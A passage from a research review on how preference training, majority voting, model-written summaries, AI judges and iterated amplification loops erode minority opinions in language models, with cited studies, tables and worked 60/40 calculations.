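Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. For the others, the information could determine whether they can afford to go. If 80% of users prefer answers that leave it out, as in the 80/20 example, then at β = 0.1 the chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million answers. The average benefit across all users could easily be higher with the grant included, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone.

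The problem arises because the reward model has no information about who is asking beyond what the question contains. If a student mentions a low income, the reward model can learn to score an answer with the grant information highly. Students who don't mention it get the answer that the wealthier majority prefers.

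## How much narrowing has been measured after one round of preference training?

In theory, preference training at the usual settings turns a 60% majority into near-unanimity. Real models are harder to assess because developers rarely use preference training on its own, and because a model can express one opinion in many different words, so varied text does not prove varied views. The available measurements come from a single round of post-training, either a developer's ordinary recipe or a controlled experiment, and none includes an amplification step.

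### The first measurements

Early studies used surveys, which record how people divide on a question. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to US survey questions with those of demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues (2023) did the same with surveys from many countries. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, cite both as evidence that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. This concentration is a loss in the default share, the first of the three things the forty people who prefer B could lose.

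Kirk and colleagues measured the variety of text instead, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), they found that RLHF made a model's answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. This is weaker evidence about opinions, because a model's answers could share a style and still split 60/40 on the substance.

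### Which stage removes the variety

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the stage of training that causes the narrowing. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix of sources. A third group, RL-Zero, went through only the reinforcement learning.

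The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. They measured the answers' variety of meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the original model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
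| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO is the only preference training in the table, and it accounts for about a third of Instruct's loss of variety and very little of Think's. Most of the narrowing happened earlier, when the models copied example answers. Think had only two teachers, and it had little variety left by the time it reached DPO. The teachers had their own post-training, so some of the narrowing may still come indirectly from preference training. With broader data, Instruct regained a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost.

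Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, the narrowing that remained ranged from under 10% of the original on one programming test to 83% on a test of following precise instructions. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. The same correction is impossible for questions on which people legitimately disagree, because they have no answer key.

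On some tasks, variety of wording and variety of meaning changed in opposite directions. In story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more diverse.

The closest thing to a test of opinion used PRISM, a set of conversations between people and language models that covers contested topics. The variety of meaning in Think's answers fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On balance, Think's answers still contradicted each other, but Instruct's no longer did. The researchers could not tell whether Think's answers reflected several positions or were merely incoherent. The result suggests that default answers lost some perspectives, but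 it does not show which ones or whose they were.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot use in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They took 50 answers per request from each model and compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos when asked to write one for a self-help page.

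Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Using the original study's answers, they found that pairs with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

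The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In the original data, 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers did. People have made this comparison since antiquity, but neither study measured how often they make it now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

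The tasks are mainly creative, so the results are only indirect evidence about divided judgments. Jiang and colleagues also made no before-and-after comparison, and they leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, preference training or something else. Still, their results suggest that asking several models instead of one would do little to help an overseer who wants to hear B.

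### One long answer in place of several short ones

A fall in variety across answers can be misleading if each answer now covers more viewpoints. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after post-training for chat. They asked both versions 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, five times each, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

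The original model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model answered "both" much more often. The chat model's answers to a given question were more alike, but they averaged 412 words, up from 37. Lake and colleagues also looked for answers from the original model that contained anything the chat model left out. GPT-4 usually rated those answers as unhelpful. The researchers conclude that post-training combined several views into one reply and dropped mainly poor material.

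This is a serious objection to counting As and Bs. A model that presented both sides every time would never give B alone, yet every reader would see the case for B. Balanced answers could also explain the PRISM result, since sixteen of them would not contradict one another either. But a reply can mention B without giving it 40% of the weight, and a balanced reply doesn't help an overseer who has to pick one transit design. Using GPT-4 as the judge is another weakness, because a model with similar training may rate an unfamiliar argument as unhelpful for the same reason that the chat model dropped it.

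Lake and colleagues showed that the original Llama 2, given a few examples and some hints about content, could produce answers very close to the chat model's. Post-training seems to have selected from what the model could already do. If so, a user who asks differently may still be able to get the unselected answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found some support for this. They reworded the metaphor request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, so less common ideas appeared more often. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase was not statistically significant.

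*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate prompting method for opinions, using survey questions from 131 countries. The method describes demographic groups within a country, writes several perspectives for each group, asks a model to answer from each perspective, and averages the results. It brought the answers of four post-trained models 11% to 36% closer to the real distribution of survey answers than naming the country alone did. Asking a model to consider several viewpoints before answering did not help three of the four models and barely helped the other.

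Wu and colleagues did not test the models before post-training, so the gain may not come from recovering something that post-training removed. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population. This result would be surprising if the system represented the groups accurately, and it suggests that some of the improvement comes from averaging many answers.

### What raters and reward models favour

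The pressure towards common answers can start with the people who compare responses. Researchers who developed the prompting method verbalized sampling (2025) identified a "typicality bias" in preference data. In Skobelev and colleagues' summary, raters tend to favour responses that the original model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data would not remove the bias, because a reward model that learned the raters' choices perfectly would learn it too.

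Even a very slight bias of this kind would be enough to cause narrowing. Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and raters choose A 51% of the time only because it is more familiar. By the formula for the best trained model, B would fall to about 31% at β = 0.1 and to about 1% at β = 0.01. The bias favours familiar text rather than popular opinions, but people who hold an uncommon view may well express it in less familiar ways.

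Reward models are also less reliable where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores from six reward models. The scores matched the averages less well on the responses that divided the raters most. Some of the drop may be statistical, since divided ratings tend to average near the middle of the scale, which leaves little variation for the scores to match.

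In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whose opinions reward models favour by having seven public models score every possible answer to 493 US survey questions. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the groups that one model matched best tended to be the ones the other models matched best too, with an average correlation of 0.67 between the models' rankings. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and from people at the political extremes.

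The favoured view is therefore not necessarily the majority's. Elle also found no evidence that describing a group in the prompt could correct the reward models' biases. This matters for the third kind of loss, the loss from the record of what people prefer, because if developers keep only the reward model and discard the original comparisons, later training inherits the model's ordering of groups.

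### Training a model to take one side

The studies of released models cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of the rest of a developer's training process. In controlled experiments, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) trained models to take one side of a disagreement and then tested whether the models could still take the other.

The study used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. For example, someone who disagrees with a team leader could defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. The questions cover six such values, which concern attitudes to authority, individual choice, uncertainty, competition, long-term planning and enjoyment.

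For each value, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each pole, making twelve runs. They held back about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work or family. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, RLHF to Llama-3.1, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini.

The tests covered three abilities:

- **Default:** Which action does the model choose when the prompt mentions no perspective?
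- **Steerability:** Does it choose the matching action when told to follow each pole in turn? It has to succeed for both poles.
- **Recognition:** Given a description of a pole, can it pick out the action that expresses it? Again it has to succeed for both.

After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on essentially every test question, a result the researchers call default collapse. This was predictable, because every training example favoured that side, so the loss of steerability is more informative. Before training, on 88% of questions, the model could take either side when told to. That figure fell to 27% after only 48 updates and to 0.9% by the end of training, well over a thousand updates in. When told to take the other side, the model still chose the action it had learned. The results were almost the same for work and family, two subjects absent from training.

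The model did much better when it could answer in its own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant neutral. When told to argue against its training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 at the start and 5.12 at the end, so it still argued for the requested side, but less strongly. The 0.9% figure therefore overstates the loss for a user who wants to read the case for B, though it is accurate for a system that has models choose between fixed options.

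#### Weaker training and divided raters

With DPO, the trained side dominated default responses at every setting. Steerability was above 80% at β = 2 but below 25% at β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues report the inverse of β.) Developers who checked only default responses would have seen no difference between a model that could still represent the other side and one that mostly could not.

With RLHF, the share of questions on which the model favored the trained side rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. These figures are less reliable because the test compares the probabilities of the answer letters "A" and "B", and in many runs the trained model put most of its probability on other text. In free-form answers, steerability fell with longer training but not with smaller β. Contrary to the multiple-choice results, the models with the smallest β were among the easiest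 to steer.

Dierking and colleagues also simulated RLHF with divided raters. They reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions and trained a reward model on the result. At β = 0.001, the final model preferred the majority's side on 93% of test questions, about the same as with unanimous raters. The reward model had learned the general pattern and scored the majority's side higher on nearly all questions, including most of those where its training data favoured the minority.

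With a 55/45 split, the figure was 70%. This is the share of questions on which the model was more likely to give the majority's answer, so it doesn't mean the model gave the minority's answer 30% of the time. A model could reach 70% while putting almost all its probability on one answer to every question. In this case, the reward models had scored the two sides almost equally and often ranked them in the wrong order.

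#### Can't or won't?

When a model fails to take the other side, the recognition test shows whether it can still identify the answer that side would give. Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% to 11% in Llama-3.1. Questions where the model could recognise both sides but did not follow them were a small minority.

The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone, using the original training questions and descriptions of both poles.

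| Llama-3.1 on unseen questions | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first default figure is 50% because it averages runs trained towards opposite poles. Steerability returned after a few updates. The default mostly stayed where training had put it, although it fell to 35% in one of the twelve runs. Free-form steerability also rose above its original level, but 13% of the free-form answers were malformed, and in one run most were.

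The quick repair suggests that one-sided training had made knowledge of the other side hard to reach without erasing it. The model may have learned to pick the trained action whenever it saw two options, whatever the question. That would explain both the failures in recognition and the better free-form answers. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability, and they note that some of the recovery could be due to the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

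The repair also needs someone to supply the right answers to the recognition questions. These experiments caused losses in default answers and in steerability, but the researchers still had labelled examples of both sides.

#### Real survey questions

Dierking and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Pew survey questions, using pairs of groups whose majorities disagreed. For politics, the groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The untrained Llama-3.1 gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions. After being trained towards each group in turn, the model gave that group's answer 93% of the time on average, and its steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

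However, recognition rose from 13% to 33%, while the ability to follow instructions fell. Even before training, the model had followed instructions on many questions where it failed the recognition test. The two abilities are therefore much less closely linked than the everyday decisions suggest. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

These results come from a training signal that the researchers deliberately made one-sided, and they ran each configuration only once. Commercial training mixes many goals and rarely pushes one value so consistently, so the fall from 88% to 0.9% is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary preference training. *Spectrum Tuning* compares models before and after ordinary instruction tuning, which is closer to commercial training, and found that steerability fell significantly in just under half of the comparisons.

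## What does the amplification step do to disagreement?

The amplification step combines several answers into one before any training begins. The rule for combining them can remove B even if the next model learns the result perfectly. For voting, the size of this loss can be calculated. Tests of summaries, AI judges and mediated discussions cover a single amplification step, without the training that would follow in a loop. Only experiments that train models on their own majority votes repeat both amplification and training, and they mostly use questions with correct answers.

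### Voting among copies of the model

Christiano added a vote to guard against errors, not to settle differences of opinion. If H combines ten answers from X and each has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is, and later rounds would build on the mistake. Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that does so more consistently. His example in *universality and security amplification* is a copy of himself that wants to watch the world burn on one day in every million. A group of copies might want this on only one day in every billion, because two members are very unlikely to go wrong at once.

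His basic version draws three copies of the model, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. The copies then say which proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random from those with the most approvals. If there are two possible answers and each copy approves only of proposals that match its own, this is a majority vote. An answer with share q wins if all three copies give it, which has probability q³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). Together these give

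new share = 3q² − 2q³

The formula depends only on how common an answer is, so an opinion that the model gives 1% of the time falls to 0.03%, just as an equally common failure does.

More common opinions take longer to disappear. Suppose each new model learns the results of the vote exactly, and the next vote uses three copies of that model. B's share then falls slowly at first and faster later:

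| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's share | 40% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 19.7% | 10.1% | 2.8% |

Even an answer that starts at 49% falls to 7.5% after ten rounds. The fall is faster with more voters. With 11 voters, B falls from 40% to 25% in a single round, and with 101 voters it falls to about 2%.

The vote applies to one question at a time, so B can also become more common. If the model gives B 90% of the time on questions about rural bus routes, a vote of three raises that to 97%. B becomes less common only on questions where it was already the minority answer.

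The calculation also assumes that each vote is an independent draw from the previous model, but copies that talk to each other may not be independent. If all three repeated one draw half the time, B would still have 23% after five rounds. But voting cannot correct mistakes that all the copies make. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, argue that voting within one model family loses most of the benefit of having several voters, and that distillation makes AI judges less independent. In their system, which predicts the outcomes of product and policy changes, the student's agreement with its teacher rose from 10% to 70% over successive rounds of fine-tuning, with no matching gain in accuracy.

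### Voters who accept more than one answer

The result is very different if the copies approve of answers other than their own. Suppose every copy finds both A and B acceptable. All three proposals then tie, the system picks one at random, and B keeps its 40% in every round.

Christiano needed some of this tolerance for a different reason. He imagined a model that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of the model cannot agree on which of the other answers are good, they may be unable to identify the bad one, and the error rate stays at 1%. Voting therefore works well on open-ended questions only if the voters can recognise good answers that they would not have given.

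Human raters often accept several answers when the format allows it. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the three. One example from the paper is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

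On 85 of the prompts (79%), more than one response had the support of at least two of the three raters. A system that keeps one winner per prompt would discard the other majority-supported responses and misrepresent how much support they had. The first response won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, but they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively.

Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% therefore reflects how permissive the raters were and is not enough by itself to show that the responses expressed distinct cultural outlooks, though the raters' written reasons do suggest this in several cases. On 44 prompts, the top responses tied and an arbitrary rule picked the winner, which may explain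 much of the first response's lead.

Chua and colleagues also studied answers that most raters accepted, which differ from views that only a minority holds. Their results still affect how to read a 60/40 split. If raters have to choose between A and B, the data will show 60/40 even if nearly all of the sixty would have been content with B. A majority vote over those choices would then remove B, even though almost everyone would have accepted it.

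### Models that train on their own votes

Test-time reinforcement learning is a version of the voting loop built for mathematics. A model answers each question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and is trained to give that answer. The vote is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step, and no people take part in either.

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, tested 42 combinations of models and benchmarks and found that training on majority votes raised scores by an average of 20.4 percentage points. They also point out that the vote discards a correct answer whenever it is in the minority. Their own method, which accounts for the similarity of the reasoning and the model's confidence, raised scores by 21.7 points.

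Longer training can undo the gains. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained models on 7,500 maths problems using rewards the models generated themselves, including majority votes. Accuracy often rose early and then dropped sharply. As it dropped, the number of distinct final answers shrank until the model gave the same answer to whole batches of different problems.

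This is worse than the three-voter formula predicts, since separate votes would let each question keep its own winning answer. Ye and colleagues explain that the model is rewarded for agreement, and the easiest way to agree is to make the same answer more likely on every question. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a similar pattern on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. The share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster when a model trained on votes than when it trained on the true answers.

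Ye and colleagues avoided the collapse with two changes. They rewarded each answer in proportion to how often it appeared, and they applied training directly only to the reasoning, not to the words of the final answer. On nine benchmarks, one of their models averaged 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for the best version trained on majority votes and 43.9% for one trained on true answers. But this reward would still favour the majority on a question of opinion, giving A 0.6 and B 0.4.

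A wrong majority also reinforces itself, because training rewards the wrong answer and not the right one, which makes the wrong answer more common in the next vote. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions on which the most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

Collecting more votes would not help, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show by separating two sources of error. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer from the one the model usually gives. If the most common answer has a share p and there are two possible answers, the chance of the second error with m votes is at most

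e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

The second error shrinks quickly as m grows, while the first stays the same. On a question of opinion, B can win a vote only through the second error, so reducing it speeds up the loss of B. Wang and colleagues also explain that a model generally cannot detect a wrong majority without outside evidence, because a wrong answer can also win by a wide margin.

Researchers noticed these failures because maths problems have an answer key. Opinions have none, so training on them could narrow a model's answers in the same way while the rising agreement looked like progress. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers. Whether a vote on opinions ever removes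 real mistakes is a separate question.

### Summaries of many opinions

In the original scheme, H usually reads several partial answers and writes one reply instead of counting votes. The reply can report a split exactly, as in "60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B." But the writer has to choose to include the split, and in a loop language models would do much of the writing.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well 18 models summarize people's opinions. The researchers gave the models 1,000 written opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI will change their lives. They scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1, using a small model trained on ratings from people who had written their own opinion and then read a summary.

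Each of the 18 models represented people who thought they held a minority opinion less well than it represented others. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and up to 0.08 on tariffs, where the largest gap slightly exceeded the difference in overall quality between the best and worst models. Most models also did worse on opinions that software identified as having unusual content, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

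Neither group is much like the forty people who prefer B. Those who thought they were in the minority were often just unsure, and many had said much the same as everybody else. On tariffs, the software flagged unusual reasoning within each side, so it could pick out a majority supporter with an odd argument. On AI, it picked out someone who used AI to help brew kombucha. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. The study is good evidence that summaries neglect hesitant and unusual contributions, but it did not test whether a clear position held by 40% of people gets a fair share of the summary. The scoring model is also imperfect, since its scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48.

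Even a small loss could matter in an amplification step, because H's questions split into further questions and each answer may summarise several others. An argument with a 95% chance of surviving each summary would have a 77% chance of surviving five layers.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that presenting opinions as explicit frequencies in the prompt made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that smaller models may struggle with prompts that require them to work out the frequencies first.

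Model-written statements can also cover more views than people's own statements do. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models played lawmakers from six Swiss parties and discussed 12 projects that went to a popular vote. The researchers grouped the simulated lawmakers by opinion and counted how many groups each text covered. A short statement written by a language model to bridge the groups generally covered more of a party's internal range of views than the party's press release. Press releases are easy to beat on this measure, because parties write them to present a united position. Language models playing lawmakers may also have expressed a narrower range of views than real politicians would.

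### AI judges in place of people

An amplification loop can also use AI models to judge answers, as developers already do with AI feedback. If the judges output only the majority's choice, the disagreement disappears from the data before training begins.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how people split when labelling hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. In one method, the model stated what proportion of people would choose each label. In the other, it named the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted the answers.

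On the most divided items, stated proportions were closer to the human split than repeated answers were in 98% of comparisons. The repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority's label. The prompt's wording partly explains this, since a model asked for the most likely label should name A all ten times even if it correctly estimates a 60/40 split. But AI feedback usually asks a judge to pick a winner, so the minority preference would disappear there too.

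The stated proportions were not very accurate either. On the most divided chatbot comparisons, the best language-model setup was off by an average of 18 percentage points. Every item in that set had a minority of between a third and a half, so predicting 50/50 every time would have been off by at most 17 points. A small model trained on human labels was off by an average of only 9 points, but it may have predicted a nearly even split every time. On a random sample of chatbot comparisons, its predictions of which items would divide people had almost no correlation with the real disagreements, while the best language-model setup had a correlation of 0.23.

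Human labels were more clearly useful for hate speech and emotions, where the better of two small trained models was more accurate than any language model at predicting which items people would disagree about.

The type of training also mattered. On the most divided items, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers made better predictions than similar chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which one model of each type gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everybody would apply them the same way, while the chat model's output took account of people's different backgrounds. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself did not seem to be the problem.

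A panel of several AI judges would not necessarily restore the missing views. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on answers in Indian languages. In one test, five AI judges scored answers to everyday questions that three people had rated independently. On how natural the language was, the correlation between two judges was 0.36, the same as between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. The judges shared a standard that differed from people's, so averaging more of them moved the result towards that standard. Judges and people agreed more on whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check, with a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people.

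These correlations measure whether raters rank the same answers highly, not how a group of people divides over one answer. But they do show that agreement among AI judges is poor evidence of agreement among people. If five AI judges all chose A in the 60/40 case, a developer who took this as a consensus would have no reason to ask the hundred people.

### Revising a draft after criticism

The best evidence that amplification can preserve dissent comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with more than 5,000 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

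Each person first wrote a private opinion. A language model used these to write many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The group then ranked the leading candidates, and each person wrote a private criticism of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and the group voted again. People preferred the revised winner to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. In another experiment, some groups received revisions that ignored their criticisms. People ranked these lower, so the improvement was not just due to a second attempt.

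Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to each side. They used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement, then worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority. The first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, in proportion to its size, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first statements appealed to the majority, which led the minority to criticise them, and that the revised statements responded to those criticisms.

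A majority vote among three people would have cut a 29% share to 20%. The Habermas Machine also used votes, but its candidates were compromise statements that could include points from both sides, so the winning statement could still include the minority's view.

People's own opinions moved in the other direction. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Overall agreement did not change in a comparison experiment when people only read each other's opinions. A loop trained on the revised statements would therefore give the minority extra weight, while one that collected people's opinions again afterwards would record fewer dissenters. Some of the people who stopped dissenting may have changed their minds for good reasons.

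The extra weight is also only an average. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the Habermas Machine picks statements with the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. In their example, voters choose among 99 neutral statements, which they see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins. Chooi and colleagues would instead let a minority block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. For a group of 40% of voters, that share would be more than 60%.

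In the Habermas Machine experiments, the people who held the minority view wrote the criticisms themselves, and each question took them about 15 minutes. Amplification is supposed to save human time, so a loop could copy the process by having models write the criticisms. It would then depend on those models being able to argue for B. The one-sided training that Dierking and colleagues tested left a model able to argue for the other side in its own words, though less strongly than before.

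## In theory, do the losses grow with each round?

In the simplest loops, the losses grow with each round. A model produces answers, people pick the ones they like, and the next model trains on those picks. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority's preferred answer by the same factor, so a modest advantage eventually becomes near-unanimity. Whether the minority's preferred answer disappears depends on how the loop combines people's choices and on whether any training data comes from outside the loop.

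The evidence is mostly mathematical, with a few small experiments on images and short texts. The loops studied resemble iterated amplification only loosely. Picking the best of several answers is a simple kind of amplification, and training on the picks is distillation, but nobody splits questions into smaller ones.

### Picking answers and retraining

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop of this kind. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. Users choose one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets that can train later models. Choosing which outputs enter the next round's training data is called curation.

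In their analysis, the current model draws K candidates and a person picks one. The person is more likely to pick candidates with higher scores:

P(pick candidate k) = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all K candidates)

With two candidates this is the Bradley-Terry model. The next model then learns the distribution of picks exactly.

For the hundred people and a pooled reward, e^score can be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose a person sees 1,000 candidates from a model that gives A 60% of the time. The 600 As have a total weight of 360 and the 400 Bs a total weight of 160, so the person picks B with a probability of 160/520, or 30.8%. With this many candidates the update simplifies to

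new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^score

The odds of A over B therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 every round, and after t rounds B's share is

1 / (1 + 1.5^(t+1))

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches the formula for the best model under RLHF, where the factor is e^(score/β). So t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds reduce B to 1.1%, just as a single round with β = 0.1 did. At the usual β of 0.01 to 0.1, one round of preference training can therefore narrow a model as much as 10 to 100 rounds of picking and retraining.

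The loss is slower when people see fewer candidates. With two, the person has a real choice only if one is A and the other is B. If b is B's current share, then

new share = b² + 2b(1 − b) × 0.4

| B's share after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many candidates | 40% | 30.8% | 22.9% | 16.5% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Two candidates | 40% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 19.0% | 7.4% |

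The 35.2% also appeared when three copies of a model voted, because the person who picks acts as a third voter who favours B 40% of the time. B's share falls more slowly here because the person still favours B 40% of the time in later rounds, whereas all three voting copies would have moved towards A.

The number of candidates does not change where the loop ends. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-scoring answers. If two transit designs tie for the top score, they keep their original proportions relative to each other, and every other design disappears. The average of e^score also rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the guaranteed gain is largest while the model's answers still differ widely in score. These results assume unlimited samples, and in practice chance would cause further losses.

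### When the reference model moves

Repeating preference training does not always compound the loss. If the scores and reference model stay the same, a second round has the same best solution as the first, so B stays at 1.1% at β = 0.1 however many rounds developers run. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) treats this as the baseline case, in which the model reaches its limit in one step.

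The loss compounds if each round uses the latest model as its reference. Vojnović proves that the log-odds then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, B falls to 1.1% after one round, about 1 in 5,000 after two and about 1 in 290,000 after three. An amplification loop starts each round from the previous round's model, so its developers would have to deliberately keep the original model as the reference to avoid this compounding.

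Vojnović also studies groups of models that use averages of one another as references. If one model never updates, and its influence reaches all the others, every answer keeps some probability in every model, but that probability can be tiny. Suppose a model's reference gives a weight of 20% to the frozen original and 80% to the model's own latest version. The scores then count five times, so B settles at 8.1% when β = 1, the same as after five rounds of picking, and at about one in a billion when β = 0.1.

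### Adding fresh data each round

Mixing in data from outside the loop works better than anchoring the penalty. The fresh-data share is the fraction of each round's training data that comes from a fixed human or reference source. Suppose it is 20% and the fresh answers split 60/40. They alone contribute 8 percentage points of B to every round, however strongly people's picks favour A. With many candidates per pick, B settles where

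b = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4b / (0.4b + 0.6(1 − b))

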